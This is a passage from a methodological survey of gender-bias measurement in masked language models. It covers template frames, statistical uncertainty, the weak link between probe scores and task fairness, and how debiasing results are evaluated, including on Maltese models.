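The simplest remedy is to use more frames, including several tenses. Touileb recommends combining results across tenses, and she and her colleagues did this in their later census study. For generative models, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) creates 54 versions of each prompt by rewording and reordering the instructions. It leaves the test sentence unchanged, partly because an automatic paraphrase could introduce biases from the model that wrote it.

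The frames should also cover different situations evenly. A set with fifty frames about wanting a job and two about having one would mostly measure gender bias in sentences about aspirations. *BiAxisBias* (2026) describes a single prompt as one observation and recommends averaging over a balanced set of conditions chosen in advance. Choosing the frames in advance prevents a researcher from keeping only those that give the expected answer.

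In multilingual work, native speakers should check the wording of each frame. For *EuroGEST*, translators rated every gendered frame from 0 to 100 and suggested a replacement for any they rated below 100. The average rating was 98.8, and their comments led to changes in Catalan, Galician and Italian.

*Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan, 2025) instead uses the model to estimate how natural each sentence is. It weights each sentence by one divided by its pseudo-perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts the sentence's words less well. For BERT large, "She is a considerate person" has a pseudo-perplexity of 1.8 and "She is a concerned person" has 13.8, so the first counts nearly eight times as much.

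The weakness of this method is that a sentence can be surprising because of a stereotype. If a model finds "She is a roofer" surprising because it associates roofers with men, the weighting reduces the influence of exactly the sentences that reveal the bias. Shrestha and colleagues reanalysed the English half of BEC-Pro with their method:

| Occupations | Original score | New score | Variation explained by gender |
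|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly women | −1.18 | −0.83 | 24% |
| Even split | 0.40 | 0.41 | 13% |
| Mostly men | 0.99 | 1.00 | 50% |

The direction is the same in all three groups, which is good evidence that the English results don't depend on a few odd sentences. The lean towards women in female-dominated jobs shrank by about 30%. Unnatural sentences may have exaggerated it, or the weighting may have hidden part of it.

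### Reporting the spread

An average over many frames can hide large disagreements, so a study should also report how much the score varies between them. Here are invented bias scores for "nurse" in six frames, where negative values lean female:

| Frame | Score |
|---|---|
| [person] is a nurse | −1.4 |
| [person] works as a nurse | −1.0 |
| [person] worked as a nurse | −0.3 |
| [person] will work as a nurse | −0.9 |
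| [person] applied for a job as a nurse | −0.6 |
| [person] can be described as a nurse | 0.2 |

The average is −0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.56. Treating the six frames as a sample of all the frames the researcher could have used gives a 95% confidence interval from about −1.26 to −0.08. The lean towards women is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. A researcher using only the last frame would have concluded that the model leans slightly towards men.

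Adding more names or relatives to the same frames does little to reduce this uncertainty. If $F$ is the number of frames and $n$ is the number of sentences per frame, the standard error of the average is roughly:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{F} + \frac{\sigma^2}{F n}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation between frames and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between sentences in the same frame. Increasing $n$ reduces only the second term. BEC-Pro has 5,400 sentences per language but only five frames, so its results are precise for those five frames but much less precise for wording in general.

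A mixed-effects model can handle this in a single analysis. Shrestha and colleagues model the association score $A$ of a sentence as:

$$A = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{gender} + u_{\text{frame}} + v_{\text{attribute}} + \varepsilon$$

The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the gender bias, $u$ and $v$ allow each frame and each attribute to have higher or lower scores overall, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining noise. This model improves on treating all sentences as independent, but it assumes that the gender gap is the same in every frame. Seshadri's results show that the gap can vary widely. Adding a term that lets $\beta_1$ differ between frames would account for this and usually give a wider, more realistic margin of error.

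A study that ranks attributes can also report whether the ranking holds when the frames change. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) does this for stereotypes in large language models. It randomly draws two sets of paraphrases for each stereotype, ranks the stereotypes with each set, and calculates the rank correlation between the two rankings. It repeats this 200 times and averages the correlations.

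The same check helps to interpret comparisons between languages. Suppose that two halves of the English frames produce job rankings with a correlation of 0.9, while two halves of the Finnish frames reach only 0.6. Even if the model had learned the same order of jobs in both languages, a ranking from half the English frames and one from half the Finnish frames would be expected to correlate at only about $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.6} = 0.73$. A correlation of 0.7 between the two languages would therefore not be evidence that the model's stereotypes differ between them.

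## What a probe score says about a model in use

Suppose a Norwegian hospital trains XLM-R to sort job applications, and a template probe shows that the model links nurses with women. It is tempting to conclude that the system will treat male applicants unfairly, but this follows only if three things are true:

1. The model links nurses with women in general, not just in the probe's sentences.
2. The link survives the extra training that turns the model into a sorting system.
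3. The link changes which applicants the system selects.

Probe results often depend on wording and scoring, so a researcher needs several frames and metrics to establish even the general link. The extra training, called fine-tuning, is a separate obstacle. A template probe takes its probabilities from the layer that predicts masked tokens. A developer who builds a classifier normally replaces that layer with a new one and adjusts the rest of the model to fit labelled examples, such as past hiring decisions. Fine-tuning can weaken an association or add one the original model lacked. The finished classifier may also rely mainly on qualifications, even if its vectors still contain the association.

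### Kurita's pronoun-resolution test

Kurita and colleagues tested whether BERT's associations affect pronoun resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. They used GAP, a set of 8,908 pronoun-name pairs from Wikipedia, where the system has to decide which of two names, if either, a pronoun refers to. They trained a small neural network on BERT's vectors for the pronoun and the names, using 1,000 male and 1,000 female pronouns.

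The right answer was "neither" for 10.3% of the male pronouns and 9.8% of the female ones. The system gave this answer an average probability of 11.5% for male pronouns and 13.9% for female ones, a significant difference (p = 0.007). Because the training examples were balanced, Kurita and colleagues attribute the difference to BERT.

They then checked whether their bias score could predict where this happens. They sorted the vocabulary of the passages into 20 topics and computed the log probability bias score of each topic's 15 most prevalent words, using "men" and "women" in the frame "[person] are interested in [attribute]". They then scored each passage based on its topics. The system gave more probability to leaving a female pronoun unmatched when the topic was more male (Spearman correlation 0.207, p = 4 × 10⁻¹¹).

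The p-value is tiny because the sample is large. It fits a sample of about 1,000 passages, the number of female pronouns in the training set:

$$t = \rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}} = 0.207\sqrt{\frac{998}{1-0.207^2}} \approx 6.7$$

With that many passages, even a correlation of about 0.08 would be significant at the 1% level. The p-value is strong evidence that the correlation is not zero, but it does not measure its size. Squaring 0.207 gives 0.043, so the ranking by topic accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the ranking by "neither" probability. If both measures are roughly normally distributed, then of two random passages, the one with the more male topic has the higher "neither" probability about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Kurita and colleagues greatly overstate the link when they call the two "highly correlated" in their introduction.

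The cause of the correlation is also uncertain. Passages about male topics may be harder, for example because they mention more people. The system would then also leave more male pronouns unmatched in them, whereas a stereotype should make it leave fewer. Kurita and colleagues do not report the correlation for male pronouns, which would help distinguish these explanations. Their system also seems to have used BERT's vectors without fine-tuning BERT itself, so the result is little evidence of whether associations survive fine-tuning.

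### Changing the bias and watching the task

A more direct test is to change the bias deliberately and see whether the task results change too. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) did this across hundreds of trained models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They used word2vec and fastText, which produce fixed word vectors like GloVe's, and measured bias in the vectors with WEAT. To raise or lower the bias, they removed sentences from the training text or, after training, moved pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart.

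They then used the vectors in systems for pronoun resolution and for detecting hate speech. For pronoun resolution, they compared accuracy on sentences that match a gender stereotype with accuracy on sentences that contradict it. For hate speech, they compared accuracy on posts aimed at different groups. These are the results for gender:

| Task | Link between WEAT and the gap in task performance |
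|---|---|
| Pronoun resolution, English | Moderate positive correlation with word2vec, none with fastText |
| Hate speech, English | No overall correlation |
| Hate speech, Spanish | No positive correlation, and a moderate negative one for precision with fastText |

The overall result for English hate speech hides two opposite trends in recall, the share of hateful posts that the system finds. Higher WEAT scores went with larger recall gaps when the researchers edited the finished vectors, but with smaller gaps when they changed the training text. Lowering the WEAT score could therefore have made the system more or less fair, depending on the method.

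Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that WEAT is not a reliable measure of progress in reducing bias. They expect more complex models to behave no better, but they didn't test any masked models or template probes.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, object that the two sides of this comparison often measured different biases. One of the WEAT tests asks whether maths is closer to male words and the arts to female ones, while the pronoun task, WinoBias, is about occupations. They repeated the English experiment with 45 sets of vectors per condition and also ran WEAT on words taken from the task data. The table gives the range of Spearman correlations for gender:

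| Task | Words from the task | Original WEAT words |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun resolution | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

Matching the words raised the correlation for pronoun resolution from almost none to very strong. But Katô and Miyao also used the task's occupations to choose which associations to strengthen or weaken. The result therefore shows that changing the link between "doctor" and "he" affects how a system resolves pronouns in sentences about doctors, but not that a general gender score predicts behaviour in other tasks. At a WEAT score of 0, the system still scored about 0.1 higher in F1 on stereotypical sentences.

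Matching the words made little difference for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a post can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so a single word's association has less influence on the answer.

*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports a similar problem with language models. An earlier study had found that a measure of bias inside a model correlated strongly with bias in a task, but that study used the same data set for both measurements. When *Choose Your Lenses* measured the model's internal bias on a different data set, the measure explained only 2.5% of the variation in the task results. Template probes nearly always use different sentences from the task, so they probably have this problem too.

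### Bias in a model and fairness to its users

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, tested template scores on 13 masked models, including mBERT. They computed Kurita's log probability bias score, along with two versions of WEAT. To measure fairness, they used sentences such as "Cal whined and started to [MASK]", which men and women had completed in an earlier study. By this measure, a model is unfair if its top predictions match one gender's answers more often than the other's.

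Here are six of the 13 models. Positive bias scores lean male, and the gap is in percentage points:

| Model | Log probability bias score | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base, uncased | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| BERT large, cased | −1.10 | −0.07 |
| mBERT | −1.98 | 0.89 |
| DistilBERT | −0.46 | 1.63 |
| RoBERTa base | −2.32 | 0.14 |
| ALBERT base | −7.02 | 0.74 |

Cabello and colleagues conclude that the bias score and the gap are uncorrelated. RoBERTa base, for example, has a large bias score but one of the smallest gaps, while DistilBERT has a fairly small bias score and the largest gap. They publish only the sign of each correlation, but their figures for all 13 models give a Spearman correlation of −0.07 between the size of the bias score and the size of the gap. With a second measure of fairness, based on how highly the model ranks people's answers, the correlation is 0.08.

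This result is weaker evidence of independence than it seems. With 13 models, a correlation must be stronger than about ±0.55 to be significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate one. The gaps were also so small that there was little unfairness to predict. The sentences were in English, even for mBERT, and the models were not fine-tuned for a task.

Cabello and colleagues also argue that there is no general reason to expect a link. They imagine a region where southerners often use the word "northern" in complaints and northerners never use it. A program that rates the emotion in texts learns to treat "northern" as negative, which looks like a bias against northerners. Removing this association doesn't affect the ratings of northerners' texts, because they don't use the word, but it makes the program less accurate on southerners' texts.

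This argument separates the people a text describes from the people who write it. It applies well to a search engine or spelling checker, where fairness means working equally well for all users. It matters less for the hospital's sorting system, because an application describes the person the decision affects.

### Other languages and newer tests

Of these studies, only the one by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues measured the link in a language other than English, and adapting the method to Spanish took considerable work. The existing Spanish version of WEAT kept names such as "Amy", which are uncommon in Spanish and suggest a higher social class. Nearly all its nouns for science and the arts were feminine, so the researchers replaced many of them with adjectives that have two forms, such as "científico" and "científica" (scientific). They left Spanish out of the pronoun task because grammatical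 gender would reveal the answers. They also had fewer data points than in English, which makes the Spanish results less certain.

Multilingual research rarely measures bias through a model's performance on a task. Only 8 of the 106 papers surveyed by Gamboa and colleagues did so. According to *EuroGEST*, multilingual tests of applications have mostly examined machine translation, for example by checking whether a system follows stereotypes when it translates from a genderless language into a gendered one.

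Newer studies mostly examine generative models. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) argues that earlier work may have missed a link because it measured the model and the task with different metrics. It used the same metric for both and found that a model's biases can carry over to tasks when people prompt it. This supports Katô and Miyao's point about matching, but developers usually fine-tune mBERT and XLM-R, which changes the model's parameters, while prompting does not.

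*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the overall evidence as mixed, with weaker links under fine-tuning than under prompting. However, its example of a weak link under fine-tuning is a study by Cabello and colleagues that did not involve fine-tuning, so this contrast has less support than it appears.

*When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) changed only the stated gender of a person in a decision task. In five of six models, men had the lower probability of a favourable answer. One might have predicted the opposite from models' tendency to link men with leadership and professional work.

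Stereotype scores also depend on the kind of task. In *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026), English scores ranged from 0.5 to 0.8 when the task was explicit but from 0.1 to 0.4 when models wrote stories. In Chinese, the scores for different tasks overlapped much more, at 0.2 to 0.7. A result from one task may therefore not hold for another task, or for the same task in another language.

None of these studies links a template score for mBERT or XLM-R to decisions about people in a language other than English.

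### Using a probe to judge bias reduction

Researchers also use probes to check whether an attempt to reduce bias has worked. Bartl and colleagues swapped the gendered words and first names in GAP, the collection that Kurita and colleagues used for pronoun resolution. They fine-tuned English BERT on the result by having it predict masked words, then ran BEC-Pro again. These are the average association scores:

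| Occupations | Female words, before | Female words, after | Male words, before | Male words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly women | 0.50 | 0.36 | −0.68 | −0.14 |
| Even split | −0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Mostly men | −0.83 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

The score for female words with male-dominated jobs changed the most, from −0.83 to 0.13. Before fine-tuning, naming such a job reduced the probability of a female word to about 44% of its prior. Afterwards, it raised the probability to about 14% above its prior. The gap between male and female words fell from 0.99 to 0.08 for these jobs and shrank from −1.18 to −0.50 for female-dominated jobs.

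The cause of this is less clear. Bartl and colleagues did not report a comparison with BERT fine-tuned on the original GAP text, which already has equal numbers of male and female pronouns. Some of the change may therefore come from extra training on balanced text and not from the swapping. The score would also rise if fine-tuning lowered the prior probability of female words. The researchers note that the swapped text contained slightly more female words and names than male ones, which may have affected the results.

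They tested the new model only with the same probe, not on a task. They reported no German scores after fine-tuning because the probe had not worked in German.

### English methods on Maltese models

*From Measurement to Mitigation* applied four methods developed for English to the Maltese models BERTu and mBERTu:

- Counterfactual data augmentation adds gender-swapped sentences to the training text.
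- Dropout regularisation randomly switches off parts of the model during further training.
- GuiDebias fine-tunes the model on short sentences about gender while trying to preserve its language skills.
- Auto-Debias repeatedly adjusts prompts and target words, and fine-tunes the model to reduce the bias they reveal.

The study measured the results with CrowS-Pairs, where 50 means no overall preference, and SEAT, where 0 means no association:

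| Method | BERTu, CrowS-Pairs | BERTu, SEAT | mBERTu, CrowS-Pairs | mBERTu, SEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.40 | 0.530 | 51.20 | 0.540 |
| Data augmentation | 49.19 | 0.460 | 48.83 | 0.462 |
| Dropout | 53.92 | 0.737 | 50.16 | 0.345 |
| GuiDebias | 55.46 | 0.529 | 53.31 | 0.281 |
| Auto-Debias | 52.78 | 0.495 | 54.56 | 0.341 |

*From Measurement to Mitigation* concludes that data augmentation worked best, because it lowered both scores in both models. This is reasonable for BERTu, because the dropout run used the same sentences without swapping and changed the CrowS-Pairs score much less, so the swapping itself probably had an effect.

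The conclusion is weaker for mBERTu. The study treats lower CrowS-Pairs scores as better, but a score below 50 means that the model prefers the anti-stereotypical sentences. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) counts scores closer to 50 as better. By that standard, mBERTu hardly improved, since its score went from 1.20 points above 50 to 1.17 points below. GuiDebias and Auto-Debias gave conflicting results, lowering mBERTu's SEAT score considerably but moving its CrowS-Pairs score further from 50.

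Grammatical gender caused another problem, because the program that swapped the words did not adjust the verbs and other words that have to agree with them. In Maltese, replacing "hu" (he) with "hi" (she) before "jaħdem" (works) creates an error, because the verb should become "taħdem". In a sample of 200 swapped sentences, 25.5% had grammatical errors. Training on such sentences could make a model worse at Maltese, which might also move its CrowS-Pairs score towards 50. The study did not test the models on any application, so it can't rule this out.

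### Why a better score is weak evidence

A bias score may fall after training because the model has lost the association, because its predictions have changed only for the words and sentence types in the probe, or because its predictions have become noisier. These possibilities matter most when researchers choose a training method because it improves a particular score, since they are then likely to select methods that suit that score.

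*How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023) tested this on two English models, BERT large and ALBERT large. It compared three methods: training on gender-swapped text; Context-debias, which retrains the model to separate its vectors for stereotyped words from those for gendered words; and Sent-debias, which removes a gender component from the finished vectors. On BERT large, Context-debias greatly improved the SEAT score but worsened the log probability bias score, while Sent-debias did the reverse. A researcher choosing between these two methods with only one of the metrics would have picked the method that did worse on the other.

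They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish the vectors of female words from those of male words, then applied it to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer". After Sent-debias, the classifier predicted the stereotypical gender of these words in ALBERT large almost as accurately as before, though with less confidence. The method had weakened the association without removing it, so a system built on the model could learn to use it again.

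Finally, they fine-tuned the models to identify people's professions from short biographies and to detect toxic comments. One of their measures was the gap in true positive rates:

$$\text{gap} = P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid y = 1, \text{woman}) - P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid y = 1, \text{man})$$

Here $y = 1$ means the person is, for example, a surgeon, and $\hat{y} = 1$ means the system identifies them as one. If it identifies 80 of 100 female surgeons and 90 of 100 male ones, the gap is −10 percentage points.

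None of the three methods significantly reduced this gap on its own. Removing or swapping gendered words in the task's own training data worked better, and swapping them in both the original training data and the task data worked best. Sent-debias did significantly improve another measure, how much a prediction changes when the gender in a text is swapped. But in these tasks it removed gender information from the vector of the whole text just before the classifier used it, which is closer to changing the final system than to changing the original model.

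These results suggest that reducing bias in a model can help, but the task data often matters more. A study of bias reduction should therefore test the finished system. For example, *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) reports BERT's bias scores, fairness on tasks including biography classification, and general task accuracy after each round of training.

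### What a bias test has to define

Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined four bias tests, including CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, as measuring instruments. They found that the tests often did not state clearly what they measured and relied on unstated assumptions about what a stereotype is. A test needs to define the stereotype, explain why it is harmful and to whom, and use sentence pairs that isolate it. Without these, a score of 60% describes the model's preferences among certain sentences, and there is no basis for calling it a measure of harm.

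Bartl and colleagues meet part of this requirement. They define bias as a closer association of one gender with a profession, and name two harms it could cause. It could hide women's real participation in a job, and it could disadvantage applicants if a hiring system uses the model. BEC-Pro provides evidence about the association and, through the workforce statistics, about the first harm, but not about hiring.

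*When the Top Answer Decides* is more specific, because it defines several kinds of bias and assigns a harm to each. It counts an answer that changes with a person's stated gender separately from a preference for stereotypical sentences. For the hospital in Norway, bias could similarly be defined as giving different ratings to two applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. The hospital could test for this by changing the names and pronouns in real applications and comparing the ratings, which requires no assumption about how a template score carries over to hiring.
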